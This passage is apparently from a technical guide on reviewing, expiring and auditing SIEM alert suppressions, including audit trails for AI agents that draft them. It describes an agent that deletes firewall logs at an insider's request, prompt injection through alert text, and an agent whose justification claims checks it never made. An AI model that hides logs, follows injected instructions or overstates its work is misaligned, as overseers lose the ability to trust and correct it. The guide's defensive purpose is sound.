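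A longer term would cover the June run, but the suppression would also be active for months when the job isn't running. It would be better to set start and end dates around each run, such as 29 June to 2 July, so that the suppression is active for about 16 days a year. If the job runs late, the alerts will appear and someone will spend an hour or so on them. A few quiet weeks after the suppression expires don't prove that the job no longer runs, because it may not be due yet.

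Broad suppressions should have short terms. In the earlier backtest, an exclusion that checked only the launcher's name hid 20 unrelated alerts in four weeks. A team might accept that loss for a week or two while it writes a better exclusion, but not for six months. A suppression that a language model applies without prior approval may also need a short term, even if it is narrow.

How a suppression should end also depends on how much work the returning alerts would create. If a suppression removes two alerts a month, a lapse adds six minutes of work a month, so the team can let it end without a warning and see whether anyone asks for it again. A lapse of the backup exclusion adds 20 hours of work a week, which is a reason to send the warning early and perhaps to end the exclusion on one of the 12 servers first. Ending it on one server would add about 33 alerts a week, or 100 minutes of work,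 and show whether the tool still causes the noise.

The table applies these considerations to the invented company. The terms are judgements, and another team could reasonably choose differently.

| Suppression | When the activity occurs | Breadth | Noise after a lapse | Possible term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart loop after a faulty update | Every few seconds | One program on 12 servers | Thousands of alerts a night | One day |
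| Launcher's name, as a stopgap | Nightly | Any machine | 400 alerts a week | Two weeks |
| Narrowest backup exclusion | Nightly | One chain of programs on 12 servers | 400 alerts a week | Six months |
| Quarterly archive | Four nights a year | One account on one server | 20 alerts a quarter | Four days around each run |

### Many expiries on one day

A SOC that introduces expiry may already have hundreds of suppressions without end dates. If it has 900 and sets them all to expire in three months, they will lapse on the same day. The team will probably renew them in bulk to avoid a flood of alerts, and they will all expire together again three months later.

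Spreading the first end dates over 13 weeks would reduce this to about 70 a week. The broadest suppressions should expire first, since they may be hiding the most. A smaller version of the problem arises when a team installs a new set of rules and writes dozens of suppressions in one week. Software can prevent it by moving each end date forward by a random number of days, up to a week or two.

The day of the week on which a suppression expires also matters. If the backup exclusion lapses on a Friday, more than 100 alerts could arrive over the weekend, when the storage team isn't there to explain them. A lapse on a Tuesday gives analysts several working days to find out what has changed. If too many alerts still return at once, the team can restore the noisiest few suppressions for several days, with the usual approval for urgent changes, and leave the others off.

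## Re-review: checking suppressions that still stand

When a suppression is about to expire, the team has to decide whether to keep it, and a re-review gives them evidence for that decision. After the warning about the backup exclusion goes out in late August, for example, the re-review checks whether the facts in the March request still hold. Suppressions without an end date need re-review even more, because nothing else prompts anyone to reconsider them.

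### Reviewing the backup exclusion

The reviewer, ideally not the analyst who wrote the suppression, reads the justification and contacts the owner it names. In this example, the head of the storage team left in May. A successor confirms that the company still uses the backup tool but says two of the 12 servers moved to another product in June. If nobody will own a suppression, the reviewer should let it expire, since nobody can say whether the activity is still expected.

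The reviewer next counts recent matches. An exclusion leaves no alerts to count, so the reviewer runs the rule over stored logs with `selection and not filter_backup` changed to `selection and filter_backup`, which returns the events that the exclusion hid. Any other filters should stay in the condition, or the count will include events that they would have hidden. The query finds 1,365 events in four weeks, compared with 1,590 in the March backtest. None of the 1,365 came from the two servers that changed product. In a product that keeps suppressed alerts, such as Secureworks' Taegis, the reviewer can search for those instead.

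Reading all 1,365 events at three minutes each would take 68 hours. A short program can decode the commands, remove the dates and group identical scripts. It finds the March script in 1,325 events and an unfamiliar one in the other 40. The unfamiliar script is a weekly restore test that the storage team added in June. It is harmless, but the exclusion hid it from the SOC for two months and would have hidden a hostile script too.

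The reviewer then repeats the test from deployment, in which a harmless encoded command from an ordinary shell should still raise an alert. A colleague also runs a harmless imitation of an attack through the backup service. This rule should not fire, so the reviewer notes whether any other rule detects what the script does. If none does, an intruder who controls the service could do the same unnoticed. Several versions of each attack are worth trying. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite an experiment in which Uetz and colleagues evaded nearly half of a set of widely used SIEM rules in a live company network.

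Finally, the reviewer decides whether to keep, narrow or remove the exclusion. Here they would delete the two servers from the list, add the restore test to the justification and send the renewal for approval. If the company had retired the tool everywhere, the reviewer would remove the exclusion. If one of the hidden commands has no explanation, they should switch off the exclusion at once and start an investigation.

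### When a suppression matches nothing

A suppression with no recent matches can often be deleted. The company may have uninstalled the software, which the owner and the software inventory can confirm. But the activity may instead be seasonal. The quarterly archive on the finance server runs on only four nights a year, so a four-week count will usually miss it. The reviewer should check when past matches occurred and count matches over at least one full cycle.

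The count can also be zero because the logs have stopped. The monitoring software on a server may have failed, or an update may have renamed the field that the rule tests. The rule then can't detect anything on that server, which is a far more serious problem than an old exclusion. Yang and colleagues came across missing logs at the Illinois supercomputing centre. Their table lists no alerts for the day of one successful attack because that day's alert log was missing, although the monitoring tool had raised some, according to the incident report.

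It therefore makes sense to check the logs first. The reviewer can count all process records from the servers, regardless of rule, and run the test command again. Until both checks succeed, the reviewer can't tell from a zero whether anyone needs the suppression.

A count of zero returned alerts can also mislead when exclusions overlap. If two exclusions cover the same events, switching off only one brings back no alerts, so each looks unnecessary. A reviewer who then deletes both will get all the noise back.

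SOCs often tolerate detection rules that produce no alerts, sometimes for good reason. Some of the organisations that Vermeer and colleagues studied kept old rules for severe threats in case an attack came. A suppression that matches no alerts offers no such protection, so the team should normally remove it once they know that the logs are arriving and a full cycle has passed. If removing it was a mistake, the team will see the alerts return.

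### Choosing what to review first

If each review takes two hours, a SOC with 900 suppressions needs 1,800 hours to review them all, roughly a year's work for one person. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran argue that telling people to review their exclusions is useless without giving them an order to follow. They set the order using the grid that sorts path values by breadth and by what an attacker needs in order to match them. Of the 5,336 path values in the Sigma exclusions, they start with the 657 that are broad and that any user can match. They would leave alone another 984 that name a specific file and require privileged access.

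That cuts the first round to an eighth of the values but leaves 3,695 in the middle. Some of the 984 probably shouldn't wait. A team should move exclusions for programs that attackers can misuse in place, such as `rundll32.exe` and script interpreters, up the list.

Other criteria can help to order the rest:

- **Sole coverage.** Exclusions on the only rule for an attack technique should come early. The Sigma collection had 63 of them still in force, few enough to review them all. A company should count only the rules it actually runs, and compare technique numbers rather than the names of ATT&CK's broader categories. SigmaHQ relabelled its whole collection in April 2026 after ATT&CK renamed one of those categories.
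- **Age.** The longer ago someone last checked a suppression, the more likely it is that the software or the owner has gone. New suppressions also need an early look. If the company keeps process logs for 90 days, a review on day 80 can still examine everything the suppression has hidden.
- **Match count.** A high count is not a danger sign in itself, since 1,325 copies of one backup script are less worrying than 20 events that all differ. A sudden rise, or a new kind of event among the matches, is a better reason to look.

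The table applies these criteria to four suppressions at the invented company.

| Suppression | Who can match it | Another rule for the technique? | Last checked | Matches in four weeks | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any program in a Temp folder | Any user | No | Three years ago | 20, all different | First |
| Any program named `chrome.exe` | Any user | Yes | One year ago | 300, mostly alike | Second |
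| Old scanner, by full path | An administrator | Yes | Two years ago | 0 | Third, as a quick removal |
| Backup exclusion | Whoever controls the backup service | Yes | Six months ago | 1,365, in two groups | Fourth, before its expiry date |

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran acknowledge that their ordering does not identify which exclusions are wrong. Because a narrow exclusion may be a mistake, and a broad one may be right if the software runs everywhere, a team should also pick a few suppressions at random from the back of the queue each month.

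### What a clean sample shows

Suppose that a reviewer picks 300 hidden events at random, reads them all and finds no attack. If a share *p* of the hidden events belonged to attacks, the chance of drawing *n* clean ones would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the formula to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

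| Clean events read | Upper 95% bound on the share of attack events | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,500 hours |

A bound of 1 per cent is weak reassurance. At the Illinois centre, about 0.01 per cent of alerts came from successful attacks. If hidden events had the same rate, a sample of 300 would be clean 97 per cent of the time, so the reviewer would learn very little from a clean result. Lowering the bound to 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 clean events, and the backup exclusion, which now covers ten servers, would need about 90 weeks to hide that many. If the true rate were 0.01 per cent, a sample of that size would contain three attack events on average, so it would probably not be clean.

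The formula also assumes independent trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Attack events are not independent, because one intrusion can produce a thousand of them or only one. Three attacks account for all 1,114 of the attack alerts that Yang and colleagues counted in the later period. A random sample of 300 alerts from the day of each attack would have had very different chances of including at least one of them:

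| Attack | Attack alerts | All alerts that day | Chance that 300 random alerts include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database break-in | 1,101 | 17,839 | Almost certain |
| Denial of service through an open port | 12 | 17,946 | 18% |
| Cryptocurrency mining by an internal account | 1 | 24,921 | 1.2% |

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer recognises only half of the attack events they read, the bound for 300 clean events doubles to 2 per cent.

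Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for rare attacks, and reviewers should spend most of their reading time on events that stand out. To find such events, Yang and colleagues ranked alert types by rarity, then added up the ranks of the different types that each machine raised in a day. All three attacks had unusually high scores. Three cases are not many, but the approach is sensible. For the backup exclusion, a reviewer could start with scripts seen for the first time, runs at odd hours, and servers that raised other unusual alerts on the same day.

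Reading old events, even well-chosen ones, finds only attacks that have already happened. The simulated attacks in the review show whether the team would notice one next month. A team needs both, and can also read a small random sample of events to check its ideas about what looks unusual.

### Letting a few alerts through

A holdout lets a small random share of the matching alerts reach analysts as if the suppression did not exist. Fraud detection uses the same idea. Stripe, a payments company, uses machine learning models to stop fraudulent transactions, which changes the outcomes it would use to judge the models. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat explains how adding randomness to the live system makes correct evaluation possible.

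Suppose the company holds out 2 per cent of the backup exclusion's matches. Analysts get six or seven of these alerts a week, which take about 20 minutes to handle and regularly show them what the exclusion is hiding. The restore test ran on ten servers a week, so it would have had a better than even chance of turning up within four weeks of its introduction in June, long before the August review. If the alerts stop, the team has a reason to check whether the tool is gone or the logs have failed.

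A holdout is much less useful for catching a rare attack. An attack that produces one matching event has a 2 per cent chance of reaching an analyst. The chance rises to about 10 per cent with five events and 64 per cent with 50. Collecting 300 held-out events, enough to give the same 1 per cent bound as before, would take most of a year.

Held-out alerts take up analysts' time and can also trigger automated responses. If the rule automatically isolates machines, a held-out alert could cut off a server in the middle of its backup. The team would have to disable that response for held-out alerts and accept a slower reaction if one of them is real. Analysts who know that an alert is normally hidden may close it unread, so the system should label it as held out only after they have recorded a verdict.

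A Sigma rule can't make a random choice, so the choice has to happen elsewhere, for example in a later step that closes most of the alerts. The choice should not depend on anything an attacker controls, such as the command text. Nobody seems to have published results from using a holdout on detection suppressions.

### WithSecure's reminders and counts

WithSecure, whose security software monitors individual machines, has built review reminders into its console. A banner appears on any suppression that nobody has updated for more than 30 or 90 days. At 90 days, another banner at the top of the page links to a list of all the outdated suppressions. WithSecure advises customers to go through the list, check the original reason for each suppression, tighten or disable it, look for duplicates and watch new detections afterwards. The company says the product has no built-in way to verify that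 a suppression still matches what its author intended.

The reminders depend on the date of the last update, which may not be the date of the last review. Widening a suppression resets the reminder period, but a review that rightly leaves it unchanged apparently does not. The suppression stays in force even if analysts ignore the reminder banner.

The console also counts the detections that each suppression has closed and lists them for inspection. When WithSecure (2024) introduced the feature, it said each suppression would produce at most one closed detection every 24 hours. A count of 28 over four weeks therefore means the suppression matched at least about once a day, and perhaps thousands of times. Unlike a holdout, the daily detection is not chosen at random. If backups start at 1 a.m. every day, the recorded match will nearly always be a backup, and an intruder who meets the same conditions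 at noon would leave no detection to review.

Some suppressions are missing from the list. WithSecure's response team had set up exemptions for customers at an earlier stage of the detection process, where they prevent detections from being created. Customers who want to review these exemptions have to ask for them.

### What should prompt a review

A fixed schedule prompts a review even if nobody notices a change. Microsoft's *Manage Alert Suppression Rules*, guidance for its database security product, tells teams to document the reason for each suppression and reassess it periodically, though it names no interval. But a suppression can become unsafe between reviews. If the company reviews the backup exclusion every September and someone steals the service account's password in October, the exclusion could help hide the thief's activity for 11 months.

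| Event | Suppressions to review |
|---|---|
| The rule's detection logic changes | All those that apply to the rule |
| The company replaces or upgrades software | Those that name the software, its servers or its accounts |
| An incident occurs | Those that name an affected machine or account, or match any event in the incident |
| New information about a threat arrives | Those on the relevant rules, and those that exempt a program attackers are abusing |

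How urgently suppressions need re-review after a rule changes depends on the product. When someone extends a Sigma rule, its old exclusions hide more than before, with no sign that they do. In WithSecure's product, a suppression covers one named kind of detection, and an alert may contain several. If WithSecure adds a new kind, the alert becomes visible again until someone suppresses that one too, which is noisier but safer.

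Software and threats can change together. In February 2023, Microsoft's *Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions* withdrew exclusions for two folders and two programs on Exchange, its email server. Microsoft had found that Exchange no longer needed them and that they could hide web shells, which are scripts that give an intruder remote control of a web server. These exclusions limited antivirus scans rather than alerts, but suppressions can become outdated in the same way. A customer who checked its settings against Microsoft's advice a month earlier would have found nothing wrong. Microsoft had tested the removal on Exchange Server 2019 with its own antivirus software, and told customers to restore the exclusions if anything broke.

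Teams tend to look for missing rules after an incident, but they should also run every suppression's conditions over the incident's logs. At the Illinois centre, an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency without raising a network alert, so the SOC wrote new rules for mining. An internal account later mined cryptocurrency too and raised only one alert, so a single broad suppression covering the machine it used could have hidden the whole case. If an attacker has taken over an account, the team should immediately switch off all suppressions that name it and review them later.

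News of an attack elsewhere prompts similar questions. An interviewee told Vermeer and colleagues that after each major story, clients ask whether they have coverage, and gave SolarWinds as an example. In that attack, discovered in 2020, intruders spread malicious code through updates to trusted network management software. Teams tend to exempt such software from detection, so a SOC that answers by listing its rules could be wrong. To answer properly, it must be able to search its suppressions by program, machine, account and rule.

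Event-driven reviews still miss changes that nobody reports, like the restore test that the storage team added without telling the SOC. Scheduled reviews can catch those, and they can be less frequent for narrow suppressions if the SOC reliably hears about the other events.

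## Audit trails: recording who or what changed a suppression

After an incident, investigators take an event from the logs and check whether it would have raised an alert on the day it happened. If not, they need to know which change hid it and who approved that change. They can answer these questions from an audit trail if it has enough detail to rebuild the rules as they stood at any given moment. The current rules aren't enough, because someone may have edited them since the event.

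### What an entry contains

Suppose an intruder used the backup service on SRV-11 to run an encoded PowerShell command at 02:10 on 3 September. SRV-11 is one of the two servers that moved to another backup product in June, but nobody had uninstalled the old product. To find out whether the exclusion hid the command, investigators need the exclusion's exact text on that date and the version of the rule that contained it. They also need to know who wrote and approved the exclusion, why, and on what evidence, so they can judge the decision.

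The entry for the original exclusion might look like this, with invented names and numbers:

```yaml
change: 112-1
suppression: filter_backup
action: added
rule_version: 14 before, 15 after
old_content: none
new_content: full text of the filter, with all 12 servers
author: a.moreno
approver: k.lind, 9 March 14:50
reason: request 2207
evidence: backtest and 1,590 decoded commands, stored with the request
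merged: 9 March 15:10
in_effect: 9 March 15:24
expires: 9 September
```

The audit record has to include the full text of the changed suppression, because investigators can't test an event against a summary such as "excluded backup servers". The reason can be a reference to the request, which holds the full justification. The evidence needs to be copied and kept separately, because if the company deletes process records after 90 days, all 1,590 commands will be gone from the SIEM by early June.

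Nobody edits this entry later. Each renewal, change or removal gets a new entry under the same number, so an investigator can follow the exclusion from start to finish.

### Rebuilding the rules for a chosen date

By September, the trail for the backup exclusion and its rule has three entries.

| In effect | Change | Servers excluded | What the rule looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March, 15:24 | Exclusion added | 12 | ` -enc ` and ` -enco` |
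| 6 May, 10:05 | Rule extended | 12 | The same, plus ` -ec `, another short form |
| 4 September, 09:30 | Two servers removed, exclusion renewed | 10 | No change |

The team merged the last change on 2 September, but the deployment failed and nobody noticed for two days. An investigator therefore takes the May entry, the latest in effect at 02:10 on 3 September, and runs the stored record of the intruder's command through that version of the rule. The rule raises no alert until `filter_backup` is removed, so the exclusion hid the command. Entry 112-1 lists Moreno as author and Lind as approver.

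An investigator who relied on merge dates would have used the version with ten servers. That version raises an alert for SRV-11, so the investigator would have wrongly concluded that an analyst had ignored the alert.

The rule version matters for a similar reason. If the intruder had used ` -ec ` on 20 April, there would have been no alert either, but only because the rule did not yet match that option. Removing the exclusion from the April version would not have produced an alert.

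The investigator also has to rebuild everything else that could have hidden the event, such as watchlists, central filters and suppressions that act after an alert is created, and check that the rule was running and the logs were arriving. Removing all the suppressions and then restoring them one at a time is safer because they can overlap.

Sometimes the investigator knows that an event is hidden now but not which change first hid it. They can find that change among 32 in five tests by testing the middle version and discarding half the candidates each time. This works only if the event stayed hidden after that change. Many Sigma rules alternate between widening and narrowing, and for those the investigator would have to test every version.

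In products that keep suppressed alerts, an investigator can look for the alert itself, though it may be hard to find. In *Splunk Enterprise Security*, a thread on Splunk's user forum, the user GenericSplunkUs wanted to see what an expired suppression had hidden. New alerts had begun to arrive, and the user wanted to check that they were false positives before suppressing them again. The suppression page listed only current suppressions, and a search of the stored alerts found nothing.

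Expired suppressions in Splunk can also mislead an investigator. According to Splunk's guide to version 8.0, the expiration time determines which findings a suppression covers, and those findings stay hidden after that time until someone turns the suppression off. An analyst who looks in October for a finding from August may not see it, even though the suppression has expired.

### Version control, platform logs and tickets

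Few teams have a single record with all these fields. They usually have to combine three.

| Record | What it usually contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version-control history | Old and new text, author, merge time | Console edits, lists stored elsewhere, failed deployments |
| Platform audit log | The account that changed the live setting, and when | Approver, reason, and the author if a program deployed the change |
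| Ticket | Reason, evidence, approval | The exact text, and whether anyone applied it |

The name on a commit comes from the person's own settings, so version control is a less reliable record of who changed a suppression than it looks. The service that hosts the repository has better evidence because it records which login merged the change. It usually also stores the approvals, which a team can lose if it moves to another service and copies only the files and their history.

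Microsoft Sentinel's audit table, which is still in preview, is a good example of a platform log. According to Microsoft's reference, it records the caller's name and network address, the whole rule before and after the change, and the properties that differ. In a case Microsoft describes, comparing the two versions explained a problem with the rule by showing that its edited query now referred to a different workspace, which no longer existed.

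But the table covers only analytics rules, Sentinel's name for detection rules, so an address added to a watchlist doesn't appear in it. It has no field for the approver, and its "Reason" field records why an operation failed, not why someone wanted it. Microsoft notes in its overview that customers have to turn the feature on, so if a team does so only after an incident, the table has no record of earlier changes. A separate table of activity across many Azure services can show who last edited a rule, according to Microsoft's instructions for auditing Sentinel.

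Under detection-as-code, the caller in the platform log is nearly always the deployment program. The team can connect the records by having that program write the commit's identifier into each rule it installs, and by putting the ticket number in the pull request. Matching them by date alone is unreliable because several commits can fall on the same day, as often happened in the Sigma history.

Even with these links, some changes appear in only one record. If an analyst suppresses a flood of alerts in the console overnight, only the platform log records the change. *Audit Sentinel Detection*, a query for listing changes to live Sentinel rules, gives urgency and the lack of a deployment workflow as reasons people edit rules directly. If a reviewer agrees by phone to extend a suppression to two more servers, the agreement may be recorded only in a ticket, which doesn't show whether the servers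 were added.

A nightly comparison of the deployed settings with the repository finds many of these gaps. A program exports the live rules, lists and suppressions, translates the repository's rules into the SIEM's query language and looks for differences. The console suppression appears as a live setting with no matching file. On the morning of 3 September, the comparison would have found SRV-11 and SRV-12 in the live exclusion but not in the repository. That would have exposed the failed deployment, but a few hours too late to catch the intruder's command.

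A team needs the platform log as well as the comparison. The comparison finds the difference, but someone still has to look in the log to see who caused it. It also misses a suppression that an intruder adds after one comparison and removes before the next, whereas the log would contain both changes.

### What Splunk and Rapid7 record

Splunk's *Audit dashboards* describes a suppression audit page with four panels, which show findings suppressed in the last 24 hours, the history over 30 days, changes that people made to suppressions, and expired suppressions. A manager can use them to see how many events the team is suppressing and who is doing it. The counts can show a sudden rise, but not whether a particular event was suppressed.

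When analysts create a suppression in Splunk, they enter a name, a description, a search and an expiration time. Splunk has no separate field for an approver or evidence, so a team should at least put the request number in the description. Splunk's guide doesn't mention a way to recover the old search text after an edit. Turning a suppression off is better than deleting it because the definition remains available.

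A related Splunk dashboard compares an installation with the version Splunk shipped and labels differing settings as local overrides. It would list both approved and unapproved changes, so it can't replace a comparison with the team's own repository. Splunk's release notes describe an activity log for findings and investigations, which could help when an alert left the queue because an analyst closed it, not because of a suppression.

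Rapid7, another SIEM vendor, keeps a separate audit log for each exception. According to Rapid7's *Detection Rule Exceptions*, users can open this log from the page that lists all exceptions, but not from the rule's page. The system also counts how often each exception has matched. Users can recall deleted exceptions at any time, so an investigator can find one that someone added before an attack and deleted afterwards.

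Notes on changes are optional in Rapid7's product, and an analyst can edit or delete many exceptions at once with one note or none. A team that wants a reason for every change has to enforce that itself.

Some changes also happen without an analyst. In Rapid7, an exception becomes inactive after a seven-day assessment, when its query contains invalid variables, or when Rapid7 turns it off for performance reasons. The audit trail has to include these changes because they affect what analysts see. If the exception suppressed alerts, they return and someone will notice. But an exception can also raise the priority of alerts, such as those about senior executives, and that may stop without anyone noticing.

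### Protecting the log

An intruder who can add a suppression will also want to remove the record of it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from allied countries, describes an AI agent that installs software patches. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through other software. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it.

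The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. The same limits make sense for people. Analysts need to read the trail, but neither they nor the SIEM's administrators should be able to change it. The simplest arrangement is to send each entry directly to a separate store that other people administer.

A hash chain makes tampering visible because each entry includes a hash, or fingerprint, of the one before it. If someone changes the approver in entry 112-1, the entry's fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Someone with full control of the store could recompute every later fingerprint, so the company should regularly copy the newest one to a system that person can't reach.

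A chain cannot reveal that a change was never recorded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) addresses this by having the software around the agent, rather than the agent itself, write the log entry, and by allowing the action only once the entry is in the log. The paper concludes that no action can lack a record, but this holds only if every change goes through that software. An administrator who can still edit suppressions in the console can bypass it. The deployment program should also add a second entry with the outcome, since an approved change can fail, as the one on 2 September did.

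Writing the entry first shouldn't slow anyone down. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking and recording each action beforehand added less than ten milliseconds.

The company should also keep each log entry for as long as the suppression is in force, and afterwards for as long as an investigation might be delayed. If the platform deletes audit records after 90 days, the March entry is gone by June, while the exclusion remains in force. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by the co-founder of a security company, gives some idea of the delays. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days.

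### Alerts on suppression changes

A protected log helps only if someone reads it, so a team can write detection rules for changes to suppressions. Elastic's rule *Azure Alert Suppression Rule Created or Modified* (2021) searches the Microsoft Azure activity log for successful operations named `MICROSOFT.SECURITY/ALERTSSUPPRESSIONRULES/WRITE` and labels them as a way for attackers to evade defences. Elastic tells analysts to check whether the account should be making such changes and to investigate unfamiliar ones.

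Elastic's rule covers only that one operation. An exclusion written into a Sentinel rule appears under a different name, `Microsoft.SecurityInsights/alertRules/Write`, so Elastic's rule won't match it. A team needs a similar rule for each place where it can silence an alert. The team may also want to know about failed attempts, which Elastic's rule leaves out.

Elastic gives these alerts low severity and a risk score of 21, so they could sit near the bottom of a busy queue. It also says that teams can exempt known behaviour that causes false positives. Exempting an account that changes suppressions every day would be risky, because anyone who stole the account could then silence alerts without triggering one.

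A better approach is to compare each change with the repository and raise an alert if the change has no approved pull request or if the live text differs from what the reviewer approved. Routine deployments then trigger no alerts, whether a person or an automated process makes them. The alerts should go to someone outside the team that tunes the rules, and nobody on that team should be able to suppress them.

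### When a model writes the change

Suppose the company now has an agent that reads alerts overnight and drafts suppressions for a person to approve. The entry needs the same fields as before, but "author: agent" would tell an investigator very little. For one of its drafts, the extra fields might be these:

```yaml
agent: tuning-agent-02
acted_for: nightly tuning job, owned by a.moreno
model: the vendor's exact version number
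instructions: version 31
alerts_read: 212, with their identifiers
queries: 4, with their text, time range and results
proposed: 5 October 03:12
approver: k.lind, 5 October 10:40
```

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends a permanent identifier for each agent, tied to its model version and configuration, and a named person accountable for that agent. If the team finds that version 31 of the instructions led the agent to write filters that were too broad, it can use the recorded versions to list and review every suppression drafted under version 31.

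*SARC* (2026) goes further and calls for a record of the whole chain behind each action. The record lists who made the original request, which agent planned the action, which agent carried it out and with which tool. It also includes the checks that ran, their results, and the authority that everyone in the chain shared. For example, if Moreno may suppress alerts only for servers, and the agent may do so for servers and laptops, the shared authority covers only servers. The trail would then show that a suppression for a laptop was outside that authority.

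The stored inputs matter more when an agent makes the change than when a person does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent can act differently even when the prompts look identical, so investigators can't rely on rerunning the model to see what it did. Alerts also contain text that attackers can write, such as command lines, and a model may follow an instruction hidden there (prompt injection). Investigators need the alerts the agent read to tell such an attack from an ordinary mistake.

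If a reviewer edits the draft before approving it, the trail should keep both versions. Otherwise, auditors would attribute a condition the reviewer added to the model, or one the model wrote to the reviewer.

#### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

The audit trail only works if the agent has its own login. If the agent, the deployment program and three analysts all use one service account, the platform log has the same caller for every change, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them made it.

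A borrowed login is more harmful because the record looks complete. If the agent runs under Moreno's login, the 03:12 change appears in the log under Moreno's name, even though Moreno was asleep. Moreno can't prove that, and could just as easily blame the agent for a change made by hand. The caller's network address might show which of them made the change, but not if the agent runs on Moreno's computer.

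Separate logins are still not enough when several agents share a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an "attribution gap", in which every step has a valid identity but nothing connects the final action to a task that a person authorised. For instance, the nightly job might pass alerts to a sorting agent, which then asks a second agent to write the filter. The log correctly lists the second agent but has no link to Moreno's job. Passing the job's identifier along at each step would close the gap.

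The paper cites a 2026 survey in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. It infers that about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. But the survey counted organisations rather than deployments, and an organisation that could trace actions everywhere except in one test system would presumably have counted as a failure.

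#### Official guidance on agent identity

Government agencies now agree on the main points, but their guidance still lacks much of the practical detail. The Australian guidance, from six agencies, calls for each agent to have its own identity, secured with its own cryptographic keys, and for a registry of all authorised agents. A SOC could check its audit trail against such a registry and question any change made by an unlisted agent.

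In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working on audit trails for AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation. One possible use case they list is an agent that analyses security information and recommends or takes action, which would include an agent that tunes detection rules.

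The comments led NIST to publish a post on 27 August about bad habits in managing logins. It described most of the problems as decades old. *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, @IT's Japanese report on the post, explains that NIST's first concern was people lending their own credentials to AI agents, which makes it hard to establish who acted.

NIST followed this on 27 October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for a tamper-evident trail that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments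 in November, and the planned practice guide had not appeared. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies must now use for AI.)

A separate document from NIST and two other US agencies, published on 16 October, covers incidents caused by agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents but can also apply to those that use them. The document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed, and it counts prompt injection as an instruction. A company that finds a harmful suppression written by its agent would therefore need the stored alerts and prompts to classify the incident.

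#### Checking the model's explanation

A model can write a fluent justification for any suppression it proposes. Suppose an agent writes, "All 212 alerts came from the signed inventory tool, and the owner has confirmed the activity." Its query log shows that the search returned only the first 100 alerts, and the request contains no message from the owner. Both statements may still be true, but the agent had no basis for either.

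The reviewer should therefore check each statement against a record that the model didn't write. The SIEM's log shows which queries ran and how many results came back, and the reviewer can rerun the queries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs. For the same reason, the surrounding software, not the agent, should fill in fields such as the number of alerts read.

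*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's reasoning too, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions. This can help an investigator decide where to look. For example, if the agent considered a narrower filter and rejected it, the investigator can ask for a backtest of that filter. But the logged reasoning is text the model produced, and it may not reflect what determined the result.

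A person's justification is a claim as well, and reviewers should check it in the same way. But a reviewer can ask Moreno months later what the storage team said on the phone. A model asked the same question may have no record of the original work, and would then write a new explanation.

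## Human review when a model proposes changes at volume

Sigma's maintainers took nine years to add the 1,642 exclusions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted. A model that drafts 200 a day would pass that total in its second week. The model can give each draft a fluent justification, and a person probably needs much longer to check that justification against the logs than the model needs to write it.

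### From a closed case to a pull request

Several vendors now offer tools that draft rule changes. Suppose an analyst closes one of the backup tool's alerts as a false positive. In the SIEM described in Panther's *Detection Engine*, a language model then traces the alert to the rule that raised it and checks whether the rule could be more precise. If so, the model opens a pull request on GitHub with the edited rule, a plain-language explanation and unit tests, which are short programs that check how the rule treats sample records. A person must approve the change before it takes effect.

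Panther claims that Docker cut its false positives by 85 per cent this way and that Infoblox cut its tuning time by 70 per cent. Neither figure measures how many attacks the new exclusions would hide. If the model also writes the unit tests, passing them doesn't rule out hidden attacks, because an attack the model overlooked when drafting the exclusion may well be missing from the tests too.

Splunk's Detection Builder, a chat panel inside the rule editor, leaves more of the work to a person. It suggests query text, descriptions and ATT&CK labels, which the user approves or rejects. It can't test a rule, compare two rules, save its work or switch a rule on, so it is unlikely to produce finished changes in large numbers. The chat disappears when the user closes the editor, so a team that wants the model's explanation in its audit trail has to copy it out first.

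*Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow*, a public runbook, sets out a design for such a system for Google SecOps and other SIEMs but reports no results. The agent searches the past week's closed cases for false positives and authorised activity, takes the requested exclusion from the analyst's comment, and opens a pull request that links to the case. Software outside the model then checks the syntax, tests the rule on sample events and backtests it over 30 days. A detection engineer and the head of the SOC review the result, and a security architect approves high-risk changes.

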